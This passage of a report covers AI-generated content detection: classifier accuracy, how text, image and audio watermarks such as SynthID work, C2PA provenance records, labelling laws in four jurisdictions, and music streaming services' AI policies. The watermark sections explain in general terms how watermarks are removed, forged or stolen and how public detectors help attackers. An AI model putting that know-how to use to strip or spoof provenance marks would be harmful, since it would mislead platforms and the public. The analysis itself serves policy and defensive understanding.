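| 500-word passages in an imitated style | Pangram | 90% | At most 0.6% | At least 94% |
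| Product reviews under 50 words | Pangram | 99% | 1.9% | About 85% |
| Passages of 50 tokens | Binoculars | 22% | 5% | 32% |

Only the detection of longer text passages combines high recall with a false positive rate low enough for automatic demotion. If Pangram's false positive rate stays below 0.15%, as Jabarian and Imas's results for an earlier version suggest, its precision would be at least 98%. About one in five of the image detector's flags would be wrong, so a platform could use it to choose images for human review but not to penalise uploaders automatically. The video detector would miss most AI-generated clips, and about two in five of its flags would be on real videos.

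The video and image tests were harder than the text tests because their benchmarks deliberately include deceptive or degraded material, while nobody had run the text passages through a humanizer. Copying a text from one site to another leaves every word intact, so text detectors don't lose evidence the way video detectors do when a video is compressed. They are vulnerable to deliberate rewriting, which anyone with a humanizer can do before posting.

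## Watermarks and signed provenance records: design, tests and legal duties

The company that runs a generator can add a watermark or provenance record to a file while making it. A genuine mark gives a platform much better evidence than a classifier's score, which is based on traces the generator leaves by accident. But marks can disappear when people edit or re-post a file, and many generators never add one.

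### How a text watermark works

A language model picks each new word at random, according to the probabilities it estimates. A text watermark influences these picks in a way that only someone with a secret key can recognise.

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, describe an early design that sorts words into a green list and a red list. Suppose a model has written "The weather tomorrow will be" and considers "sunny" and "bright" equally likely to come next. The watermarking program then takes four steps:

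1. It combines the secret key with the last few words and puts them through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a random-looking number. The same input always gives the same number.
2. It uses this number to put half the vocabulary on the green list and the other half on the red list. Say "bright" is green and "sunny" is red.
3. It raises the probability of every green word, so the model now picks "bright" 65% of the time instead of 50%.
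4. It repeats the process for the next word. The preceding words are now different, so the lists are too.

A detector that holds the key can rebuild each list and count the green words. It doesn't need the model or the prompt. Someone writing without the key uses green words about half the time, purely by chance. If g of n words are green, the detector's score is

score = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

which is the number of standard deviations above the expected count. A text of 200 words with 130 green ones scores 4.2, and fewer than one human text in 50,000 would score that high. A comment of 20 words with 13 green ones has the same 65% share but scores only 1.3, and about 13% of human comments would have at least as many green words. Short texts are therefore as hard for watermark detectors as for classifiers.

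Text watermarks have a clear advantage over classifiers because their false positive rate depends on chance, not on how a person writes. Someone with a small vocabulary or a formulaic style is no more likely to choose green words than anyone else. For this to hold, the detector must count a repeated phrase only once, because the same words produce the same green lists each time.

### SynthID for text

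SynthID is Google's family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. The text version replaces the green list with a knockout tournament, as Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. In a small version with three rounds, the program draws eight candidates for the next word according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may come up several times. The key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every word in each round. The candidates compete in pairs and the word with the higher score advances, with ties settled at random. The winner of the third round becomes the next word.

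The detector averages every word's scores across all rounds. Human text averages about 0.5, and watermarked text averages higher. Google's researchers generally used 30 rounds in their experiments. Each round adds evidence, but later rounds add less.

The watermark is strong only where the model has a real choice of words. In a single round with two candidates, the candidates are different words with probability 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the model's probability for word i. When they differ, at least one of them has a score of 1 in three cases out of four. The average score of the chosen word is therefore

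1/2 + 1/4 × (1 − Σpᵢ²)

If the model gives two words equal probability, this comes to 0.625. If it gives one word a 99% probability, this comes to 0.505, almost the same as for human text. A short factual answer with only one natural wording will therefore carry a much weaker watermark than a story of the same length.

Google tested how watermarking affected quality by sending some Gemini users' questions to a watermarked model and others to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by no more than 0.02%, which was not statistically significant. In a separate test on the open model Gemma 7B, watermarking with a 30-round tournament slowed text generation by 0.57%. Google then began watermarking the Gemini chatbot's text.

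Rewriting weakens the watermark because it replaces the words that carry it. Han and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on 200 watermarked and 200 unmarked passages of 200 tokens each. For each kind of edit, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score.

| Edit | Watermarked passages caught | Unmarked passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 30% of words replaced with synonyms | 98% | 0.5% |
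| 70% of words replaced with synonyms | 82% | 3.5% |
| Rewording and reordering by a paraphrasing model | 89.5% | 23% |
| Ten times as much human text added | 99.5% | 53% |

The high recall in the last two rows is misleading because the thresholds also flagged a large share of unmarked text. The AUROC was 0.91 after paraphrasing and 0.62 after mixing in human text. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector limited to a 1% false positive rate would catch about a third of the paraphrased passages and 3% of those mixed with human text. Translating passages into another language and back also weakened the watermark, with the largest effect for Chinese.

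These tests used a small open model and a public toolkit's version of SynthID-Text. Google's own detector may do better, and it can leave unclear texts unclassified. Dathathri and colleagues showed that with this option it could reach a recall of 95% at a false positive rate of 1% on the texts it classified. A platform would still need another method for the rest.

### SynthID for images, video and audio

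An image has far more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph does. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermarking system built from two neural networks. The encoder makes small changes to the pixels of a finished image, and the decoder looks for them. Google trains the two together and alters the images before they reach the decoder, so the encoder learns to make changes that survive editing. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use the same watermark for every image generator it runs.

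The researchers tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partner companies. They watermarked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of everyday edit, such as compression, cropping, rotation and colour filters. They set the detection threshold so that 0.1% of unmarked images were flagged.

| Watermark | Recall, random strength of edit | Recall, strongest edits |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% |
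| WAM (Meta) | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | About 89% | About 77% |
| TrustMark, two variants (Adobe) | 66–79% | 54–69% |
| InvisMark (Microsoft) | About 70% | About 60% |

For Adobe's TrustMark, the lower figures are for the TrustMark-P variant and the higher ones are for TrustMark-Q. Much of SynthID-O's lead came from geometric changes such as cropping, where it detected the watermark in 99.98% of images, compared with 84% for WAM, the next best. SynthID-O's weakest result was 98%, on images with several strong edits combined.

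Google ran this test on its own product and chose the edits. It had trained SynthID to withstand a wide range of edits, while some of the rival methods were not designed to survive rotation or flipping. SynthID-O's recall is still far higher than that of the detectors tested on pictures that had circulated online, but the comparison favours the watermark because those detectors had to handle images from every generator, while Google tested SynthID-O only on images it had watermarked.

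A false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 wrong flags per million unmarked images, which is too many for a large social network to act on automatically. A stricter threshold would probably lose little recall on lightly edited images. Gowal and colleagues recommend checking such thresholds on large samples, because estimates from a formula for chance matches have proved misleading.

SynthID marks the individual frames of a video. Google DeepMind said in 2023 that, for audio, it converts the sound into a spectrogram, adds the watermark there and converts the result back into sound. The figures in the table come from still images, so they don't measure how well the video or audio watermarks survive.

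Outside tests of other audio watermarks are less encouraging. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025) tested nine of them against 22 kinds of physical and digital alteration, and none withstood all 22. Physical alterations matter for music because people re-record songs played through loudspeakers. The recording is a new file without the original's metadata, so only a signal in the sound itself could survive.

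### Removal and forgery

Everyday edits damage a watermark by accident. Someone who wants to remove it can look for the changes that damage it most, or use another generative model to rebuild the image without it. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make removing watermarks at scale too resource-intensive for people who can use the detector but can't inspect its code.

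Hanlin Zhang and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this limit in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). They assume that an attacker can judge whether a text or image is still good, and can make small random changes that often leave it good. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality holds, and repeats. After enough changes, the result is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the original prompt, whichever one the attacker started with.

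None of these steps depends on the secret key. The final version is therefore hardly more likely to contain the watermark than unmarked work of the same quality. If f is the false positive rate and ε is the remaining difference between the attacker's result and a truly random choice, then

chance of detection ≤ f + ε

This bound applies to better watermarks too, because the argument makes no assumption about how the watermark works. The argument can be challenged only on its premises, which are that the attacker can judge quality reliably and that small changes can lead from one good answer to all the others with reasonable effort. These premises are easier to believe for a paragraph than for a full-length song, in which the melody, words and performance all have to fit together.

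The theorem concerns strong watermarks, meaning those that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without spoiling the work. A weaker watermark can still be useful to a platform, because people who share an AI-generated picture and are not trying to hide its origin will usually leave the watermark in place. But the people most likely to remove it, such as royalty fraudsters and propagandists, are those whose uploads a platform most wants to find.

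Attackers may also try to forge watermarks. Someone who puts a generator's watermark on a genuine photograph could make a platform label real news as AI-generated. SynthID makes the watermark depend on the image, so copying it from one picture to another should fail. Gowal and colleagues also suggest that a company accept a watermark only if the image resembles one its generator is known to have made.

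That check requires fingerprints, which are short numerical summaries of images that the company stores in a database. Fingerprints add nothing to the file, so nobody can strip them out, but false matches become more common as the database grows. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that SynthID had marked more than 100 billion items. If a database held a fingerprint for each of 100 billion items, and an unrelated photograph had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any given one, the photograph would match about 100 of them. Fingerprints therefore work better as a second check on a watermark than on their own, and a company may have to delete old ones.

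Text watermarks can also be forged. Dathathri and colleagues list stealing (learning the watermark's rules from a model's answers) and spoofing (writing text that passes as marked) among the unsolved problems. ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* reports that outsiders can tell from a model's responses that it uses SynthID-Text, which helps anyone planning either attack.

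Public detectors make attacks easier because attackers can use them to check whether a change has worked. Gowal and colleagues propose limiting how many files a user can check. The EU's code of practice and California's law both call for free public detectors, so companies can't avoid this risk by keeping their detectors private.

### Signed provenance records

Unlike a watermark, a provenance record is not hidden in the picture or sound, and anyone with suitable software can read it. When an image generator creates a record under the C2PA standard, it

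1. writes a set of claims, for example that an AI model created the image and when
2. calculates a hash of the image data
3. signs the claims and the hash together with a private key
4. attaches a certificate that says which company or product the key belongs to.

To check the file, a program recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It then uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, and looks up whether the organisation that issued the certificate is on its list of trusted issuers. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so the check fails. Editing software that supports C2PA can add a new signed record that refers to the old one, which gives the file a history.

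A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed these claims about this exact file, but not that the claims are true or that the picture shows a real event. A camera could correctly sign a photograph of a screen that displays an AI-generated image. Signing software can also have faults. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing service after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image the camera had not taken.

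Provenance records can show who made a file, when and where, as well as whether AI was used. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) told the EU code's drafters that people disagree about which signed metadata counts as personal data, and asked for clearer privacy rules.

The main weakness of a signed provenance record is that it is easily lost. Many programs discard metadata when they save a file, and a screenshot creates a new file that never had a record. The signature makes changes to the record detectable but doesn't keep it attached to the file.

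A watermark can help recover a provenance record that has been stripped from an image. The watermark can carry a number, called the payload, which in SynthID-O can be up to 136 bits long. The company that made the image stores the full record in a database under this number. A program that finds the watermark in a stripped copy can then look up the record, as heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* explains. C2PA calls this link a soft binding and also allows fingerprints to serve the same purpose.

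The recovered record describes the original file, so the hash in it will not match the copy, and a person or program still has to check whether someone has since altered the picture. OpenAI uses both watermarks and signed records for its images because each covers a weakness of the other, according to InfoQ (2026). A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, while a record can hold much more information about how someone made the file.

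A watermark usually shows that a generator processed a file, but not how much of the file it made, which is a problem for AI-assisted work. If a photographer uses a generator to remove a lamp post, a plain watermark could make her photograph look the same as an image made from a prompt. A C2PA record can list the edit if every program she used supports the standard. Gowal and colleagues leave the handling of partly watermarked files to future work.

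### Which generators add marks

Google's SynthID has become the most widely shared watermark. Nvidia was the first partner Google announced, and OpenAI, the Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs followed in May 2026. Massin (2026), who heads Google's government affairs work with the EU, added Apple to the list in July. Companies that adopt SynthID may not mark everything they generate. When OpenAI joined, it applied SynthID only to images, including those made through ChatGPT and OpenAI's API.

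Meta has published several watermarks of its own. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) describes a research demo that helps people find out whether Meta AI made an image. Anthropic attaches C2PA records to PNG, JPEG and SVG files that Claude generates. According to the compliance company Kaamel, Anthropic has not fully explained whether these files also carry a watermark.

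When several systems are in use, a platform has to run several detectors or ask several companies about each file. Each extra detector adds its own false positives, as happens when each music generator needs a separate test. To reduce the number of separate checks, the EU's code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a public signal in the file that identifies which detector to use.

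Many generators use none of these schemes. *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* (2026) reports that plenty of public models still add no watermark. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to cover. When the watermark is added in a separate step after generation, a user running the program on her own computer can skip that step. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks on open models are difficult to enforce for this reason.

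The list of signatories to the EU's code gives a rough picture of which companies cooperate. According to the European Commission (2026), 103 organisations had signed the part on marking by 18 November 2026. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and the image company Black Forest Labs. Suno, Udio, ElevenLabs, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list. Companies that haven't signed may still mark their output. ElevenLabs, for example, is adopting SynthID.

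For music services, Suno is the most important company that does not use the watermark adopted by Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs. Nearly all the tracks that Tidal tags as AI-generated come from Suno, so that watermark would identify very few of them. Even if Suno marks its songs privately, a streaming service can use the mark only if Suno gives the service access to a detector.

The gap also limits what a platform can conclude from a missing mark. Suppose 100 of 1,000 uploaded images are AI-generated and 30 of those carry a watermark. The detector finds all 30 but also flags one human-made image. Then 30 of its 31 flags are correct, but 70 of the 969 unflagged images (7.2%) are AI-generated, compared with 10% of all uploads.

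### What the law requires

Four sets of rules now require companies to mark or label AI-generated content. They differ mainly in whether the duty falls only on the company that runs the generator or also on the platform where people share its output.

| Rules | Companies that provide generators | Platforms that host uploads | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Machine-readable marks on audio, images, video and text | No duty to look for marks | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
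| California AI Transparency Act | Hidden marks on images, video and audio; free detector | Large platforms must find provenance data and show it to users | 2 August 2026; platforms from 1 January 2027 |
| China's labelling measures | Visible labels and metadata | Must check metadata and label content | 1 September 2025 |
| India's amended IT rules | Labels and permanent metadata on synthetic audio and visual content | Large platforms must ask uploaders, check their answers and label | 20 February 2026 |

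**European Union.** Article 50 requires providers, which supply AI systems, to mark what their systems generate. Deployers, which use AI systems professionally, must tell people when they publish a deepfake, or an AI-generated text on a matter of public interest that no human has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. The provider must therefore mark an AI-generated pop song, but the uploader need not label it for listeners unless it is a deepfake, for example of a real singer's voice.

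The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Most existing generators have therefore had to comply for only a few days. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker, another law firm. Content already in circulation before 2 August needs no mark, COBALT notes, so platforms' older catalogues will remain largely unmarked.

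The law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". The voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how to do this. Its main requirements, as quoted by IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, are that signatories use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, keep existing marks when their systems transform a file, and offer the public a free way to detect their marks. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC considers it the only technology that meets the metadata requirements. Fingerprints and logs of generated text are optional, and PLMJ reports that they are not sufficient on their own under the code.

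A company that declines to sign must show regulators that its own measures are adequate. Suno and Midjourney, for example, have the same legal duty as Google if they offer their generators in the EU. Whether the gap in coverage narrows will depend on how strictly national authorities enforce that duty. IPTC judges that no technical solution yet meets all four of the law's criteria.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must put a hidden mark in every image, video or audio file they generate and let users add a visible label. Text is exempt. Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that the legislature passed the law in 2024 and later postponed its start from January to August 2026. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, and only public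 authorities can bring a case.

Platforms' duties begin on 1 January 2027. They apply to social networks, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and stand-alone search engines with more than two million monthly users, according to the National Law Review. These platforms must detect provenance data in the content they distribute, tell users whether the data shows AI use and let users inspect it. They also may not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is technically feasible. The law doesn't require them to run classifiers on files without a mark or to demote anything. Music streaming services are not on its list of platforms.

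California also addresses open-weight models. From the same date, websites that offer generators for download must not knowingly host any that don't add the required marks, Mayer Brown (2025) reports. This could improve the versions that large hosting sites distribute, but it cannot stop people from removing the marking step after downloading a model, and it doesn't affect copies they already have. From 2028, California also requires makers of cameras and other recording devices to support provenance data.

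India's government issued new rules on 10 February 2026. They cover audio and visual content that looks or sounds authentic, or that people could not distinguish from real persons or events. An AI-generated song that imitates a famous singer seems to fit this definition, but it is less clear whether a song with an invented voice does. According to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, the rules exempt routine edits such as automatic camera filters.

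Chambers reports that large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answers. If an uploader denies using AI and the file has no mark, a platform can check the answer only with a classifier or other indirect evidence. The rule therefore pushes platforms towards the detectors that do worst on re-posted video. Platforms also have three hours to remove unlawful content after an official order, down from 36, according to DW. That leaves little time to examine a disputed file.

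China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require companies that offer AI generators to add both a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. They encourage but don't require watermarks. Users can ask for a file without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. The measures forbid maliciously removing, altering or forging labels.

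Chinese platforms must word their labels according to the evidence they have. If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform states that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares AI use, it states that the content may be AI-generated. If the platform has neither but finds other traces of a generator, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. A musician's recording that a classifier has misjudged would therefore be labelled only as suspected, but if the file carried a forged hidden label, the platform would state that the recording is AI-generated.

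## The music streaming services: what their detection and demotion have done

Streaming services rely mainly on classifiers and disclosure because Suno does not use the watermark that Google and OpenAI share. The services have tightened their policies since early 2025, but AI-generated uploads have kept rising. This music gets a very small share of listening in every figure the services have published, though it is much less certain that demotion is the reason.

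### Deezer

Deezer started running its own classifier in January 2025, when it received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. That year it excluded the tracks it detected from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and in June it began to label them for listeners. Uploads of AI-generated tracks rose to 60,000 a day in January 2026 and to nearly 75,000 in April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) put the number at about 90,000 a day in June 2026, when AI-generated music made up more than half of all uploads on peak days.

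These tracks have added to human-made music rather than replaced it. AI-generated tracks were 39% of deliveries to Deezer in January 2026 and 44% in April, which implies about 94,000 other tracks a day in January and 95,000 in April. If the share in June was close to half, Deezer still received about 90,000 other tracks a day. These counts depend on Deezer's classifier, and part of the rise since early 2025 may have come from the classifier becoming able to detect music from more generators.

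Deezer excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). That is more than its upload figures suggest. Deezer detected 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025, which leaves about 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or 118,000 a day. Its reported uploads averaged no more than about 90,000 a day in that period. The classifier may have found the extra tracks in the existing catalogue, but Deezer did not explain the difference.

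Deezer labels whole albums rather than single tracks to reduce errors. Deezer says its classifier misses about two in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human tracks, far better than its published method did in independent tests. Judging a whole album helps when it has many tracks from the same source. But Deezer had labelled just over 14 million albums by October 2026, about one for every three excluded tracks, so many of them must be singles or very short releases.

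Up to 85% of the streams on fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025, and Deezer concludes from this that most people who upload such tracks do so to commit fraud. That does not follow, because the figure is a share of streams, not of uploaders. A few accounts that use bots heavily could produce nearly all the fraudulent streams while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody plays.

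In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also delete AI-generated tracks used for streaming fraud and those that nobody had played for at least six months. The second rule makes exclusion from recommendations more serious, because a track that Deezer no longer recommends is less likely to get the one play every six months that it needs to avoid deletion. If the classifier wrongly flags an unknown musician's song, the song could lose its recommendations and then its few listeners, and Deezer could then delete it.

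Excluded tracks still appear in search, but before the end of 2026 Deezer plans to introduce an optional setting that will remove AI-generated tracks, albums and the artists behind them from a user's search results.

### Tidal

Tidal moved from labels to a ban in less than six months. Under the policy it published on 29 June 2026, it still accepted AI-generated music but stopped paying royalties on tracks it identified as wholly AI-generated and barred them from direct sales to fans. It began putting an "AI" badge on these tracks on 15 July and planned to extend the badge to "substantially" AI-generated music once its detection improved. Music Business Worldwide reported that the royalty rule took effect on 29 June, but according to a comment quoted by 404 Media (2026), it took effect on 15 July.

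On 24 November Tidal announced that it would delete all wholly AI-generated tracks and refuse new ones from 9 December. Giella reported that Tidal's music lead, Robert Andersen, said tagging and demonetising had not been enough. By then 43% of new deliveries were wholly AI-generated, and about 27 million tracks in the catalogue carried the AI tag. Tidal attributed 94% of those to Suno. According to Boles, Tidal had also automatically removed more than 65,000 tracks suspected of copying real artists' names.

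Andersen expected to delete about 29 million tracks by the start of 2027, two million more than Tidal had tagged. New uploads explain part of the gap, because at 80,000 to 85,000 a day, about 1.2 million more tracks would arrive between the announcement and the start of the ban.

Demonetisation clearly did not stop uploads to Tidal, though Tidal has not published a figure showing whether it reduced them. One likely reason is that distributors send the same track to many services, so an uploader who earns nothing on Tidal can still earn money elsewhere and has little reason to leave Tidal out. AI-generated music makes up a similar share of deliveries at Deezer and Tidal and more than a third at Apple Music, which suggests all three receive many of the same files. A single service, especially a small one, therefore has little power to discourage uploads.

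The ban will make very little difference to most subscribers, since 96% of the tagged tracks had no streams in the previous three months. The other 4% amount to about 1.1 million tracks that people or bots played. Before the ban, listeners could look up a tagged track, as GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) points out, and deletion takes away that choice. The played tracks probably also include a disproportionate share of the human music that Tidal tagged by mistake, because human musicians are likely to have at least a few listeners, unlike accounts that upload thousands of songs.

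Tidal's August policy invited artists to appeal if it had wrongly tagged their tracks. Boles notes that none of the reports on the ban described an appeals process, so it is unclear whether artists can also appeal to get a deleted song back.

### Spotify, Apple Music and the others

The other large services accept AI-generated music. The table shows the signals each service describes and how it responds.

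| Service | Signals | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Its own classifier | Label; no recommendations; no payment for fraudulent streams; deletion of fraudulent or unplayed AI tracks |
| Tidal | Ircam Amplify's classifier; distributors' disclosure | Label and no royalties; deletion from 9 December 2026 |
| Spotify | Disclosure of AI use in songs; staff review of artist profiles; uploaders' behaviour | Song credits; badge and no recommendations for AI-generated identities; exclusion or deletion of spam |
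| Apple Music | Mandatory disclosure; its own classifier | Visible label due by the end of 2026; deletion of AI songs with mostly manipulated plays |
| YouTube Music | Its own classifier; disclosure | Label |
| Qobuz | Its own classifier | Label; reports disagree about further steps |
| Bandcamp | None reported | Ban on music made wholly or in substantial part with AI |

**Spotify** restricts recommendations of spam or "slop" and of artists whose profiles have an AI-generated identity, but it does not restrict music simply because AI made it. Its global head of artists, marketing and policy said that it tags spam tracks, removes them from recommendations and deletes the worst of them, according to Tubefilter (2026). In August 2026 Spotify announced an AI Persona badge for profiles whose name and pictures appear to show a realistic but invented person. Artists can declare this themselves,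 and Spotify's staff also review profiles, starting with those above certain audience thresholds. Artists can appeal against a badge that staff have applied.

A fully AI-generated song released under a real person's name is therefore outside the badge policy, and unless it is spam, Spotify's published rules do not exclude it from recommendations. When The Guardian asked about unlabelled music in December, Spotify went further and said it did not promote AI-generated music in its algorithms or playlists, according to Houghton (2026), in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*. Spotify could enforce this broader rule only if it could identify AI-generated songs that nobody had disclosed.

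Spotify's best-known figures cover spam in general, not only AI-generated music. In September 2025 it said it had removed more than 75 million "spammy tracks" in 12 months (Music Business Worldwide, *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*). In October 2026 it repeated the 75 million figure and added that it had excluded more than 50 million slop and spam tracks from recommendations (McNeal, 2026, *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*). It gave no period for the 75 million this time, so this may be the old total (EconoTimes, 2026, *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations*). Some news reports described these as AI tracks, but spam also includes duplicates and very short recordings by people. Spotify has not published the AI share of its uploads (The Next Web, *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*).

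**Apple Music** began accepting AI tags from record labels and distributors in March 2026. On 20 August it told them that tags were now mandatory whenever AI had created "a material portion" of a song, composition, video or cover (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). Listeners are due to see a "Made With AI" label before the end of the year. Apple's rule covers much more AI-assisted work than the labels at Deezer and Tidal, which apply only to fully AI-generated music.

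Apple also has a classifier. Its vice president Oliver Schusser said in April that the classifier could tell which AI model had made a track, AppleInsider reported. Apple uses it mainly against fraud. Apple's *Measuring Impact* explains that the company removes an AI-generated song if most of its plays are manipulated, after a person has reviewed the case. Apple excluded about two billion manipulated streams in 2025 and put manipulation at less than 0.5% of streams, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*. Deezer's 8% is more than 16 times as high, but the two companies may define or detect fraud differently, so Apple does not necessarily have less of it.

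**YouTube Music** started labelling songs made mostly by generative AI in October 2026, such as those where AI made both the composition and the vocals. It uses its own detection tools and is working with music companies to improve them, according to *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026). The main YouTube app is due to show the same labels.

Reports agree that **Qobuz**, a small service for high-quality audio, detects and labels fully AI-generated tracks, but they contradict one another on what it does with those tracks. The Fader (2026) says Qobuz prohibits them. Music Business Worldwide says it removes only tracks that impersonate artists or are used to manipulate streams, and Giella says it keeps AI-generated music out of recommendations.

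**Bandcamp** has the broadest ban. This kind of ban is also the hardest to enforce with a classifier, because classifiers are unreliable on songs that mix human and AI-generated parts.

### What disclosure misses

On 7 December 2026 The Guardian published details of a leaked report by one of the three major record companies, which had found AI-generated tracks with millions of plays and no AI label. *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026) names Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube as services where well-known AI artists such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue went unlabelled. Houghton adds that the same release could be labelled on one service but not on another.

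Of the five services, only Tidal did not reply to The Guardian, according to Houghton. Apple said it was asking the record labels and distributors to review the tracks and add the missing tags. Apple has its own classifier but still lets the companies that deliver the music decide whether to label it. Spotify said it labels an AI persona only if listeners might mistake it for a human. But some of the artists The Guardian had pointed out presented themselves as human and still had no badge when the article appeared. YouTube labelled the tracks once it knew about them.

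The record company rated Deezer the most consistent of the services, which fits with Deezer's reliance on a classifier instead of disclosure. Deezer said that it had missed some tracks because uploaders had used tools to remove the traces of AI, and that it would probably catch them after a future update. Its claim to miss just two tracks in 1,000 may therefore hold only for files that have not been altered in this way.

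The leaked report is evidence that all five services miss some popular AI-generated tracks, but not of how often they do. Accounts of it omit how many tracks the company checked and how it established that they were AI-generated. Record companies also compete with AI-generated music for royalties, so they have an interest in stricter rules. Even so, the tracks were by some of the best-known AI artists, whom the services could have checked by hand.

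Some evidence suggests that many people do disclose AI use. Spotify said in August that it received tens of thousands of AI credits a day. That figure can't be compared directly with the roughly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks Deezer receives a day, because Spotify's credits also cover AI-assisted songs, such as a human recording with AI-generated lyrics. Nobody outside Spotify can work out what share of uploaders are honest about using AI without knowing how much AI-generated music the company receives.

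Penalising disclosed AI use makes disclosure less reliable. From 9 December, Tidal will reject any track that the distributor's metadata describes as made solely with generative AI. Distributors therefore have a reason to omit this information and hope the classifier misses the track. The same metadata can also go to Apple Music, where disclosure leads only to a label, so Tidal's policy could reduce honest disclosure across services unless distributors face a greater penalty for omitting the information.

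### Has demotion kept listening low?

In its July release, Deezer said that fully AI-generated music gets only 1–3% of streams because the company excludes it from recommendations and editorial playlists. This is plausible, since recommendations are an important way for listeners to find unfamiliar songs. But Deezer excluded every track it detected, so it had none left in recommendations for comparison. The release also doesn't give this music's share of streams before the exclusion began.

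AI-generated music makes up half of deliveries and 1–3% of streams, but the two figures cover different sets of music. Deliveries consist only of new tracks, while streams also include decades of older music. Most new tracks by unknown artists get very few plays, whether or not they are AI-generated. Suppose artists with no existing audience upload ten million tracks in a year, half of them AI-generated, and all ten million together attract 1% of a service's streams. If listeners liked both halves equally and the service demoted neither, AI-generated music would still get only 0.5% of streams.

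Tidal's figure of 96% has the same weakness. To interpret it, one would need to know what share of human-made tracks of the same age, by artists with equally few followers, also had no streams in three months. If that share were 90%, AI-generated music would be only slightly less popular than comparable human music, but if it were 40%, the difference would be large.

Apple Music offers a rough comparison, because it appears not to demote AI-generated music. 凤凰网's *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes Apple as labelling such music without hiding it or ranking it lower, though this description is the site's, not Apple's. More than a third of the tracks delivered to Apple Music are fully AI-generated, but they account for less than 0.5% of listening.

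To compare this with Deezer, it helps to leave out the fraudulent streams, since bots play the songs that their owners choose and do not need recommendations:

genuine AI share of streams = AI share of streams × (1 − fraudulent share)

If AI-generated music accounts for 1–3% of streams on Deezer and 85% of those streams are fraudulent, genuine listening to it makes up 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Deezer gives 85% as a maximum, so the true share of genuine listening could be higher. Genuine listening to AI-generated music therefore looks similar on a service that excludes it from recommendations and on one that apparently does not. A Digital Music News caption accompanying *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) also describes the listening figures from Deezer, Apple Music, Tencent Music and Spotify as largely similar.

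This comparison suggests that listening can stay low without formal demotion, but it cannot show that demotion has no effect. Apple's editors may leave AI-generated songs off playlists. Its recommender may also leave out songs that few people have played, which would have much the same effect as demotion. The companies' customers and classifiers also differ, and Apple has not published its classifier's error rates.

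Exclusion from recommendations may also have raised Deezer's 85% figure by reducing how often people play AI-generated tracks, which increases the fraudulent share of streams even if the amount of fraud stays the same. Suppose bots play a group of these tracks 85 times and people play them 15 times. If people would have played them 60 times with normal recommendations, the fraudulent share would have been 85 out of 145, or 59%.

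All these figures count only the tracks that the services detected. A track that escapes Deezer's classifier keeps its recommendations, and its plays count as human music. The correction depends on the classifier's recall, r, and on how many times as often people play a missed track as a detected one, m:

true AI listening = detected AI listening × (1 + m × (1 − r) / r)

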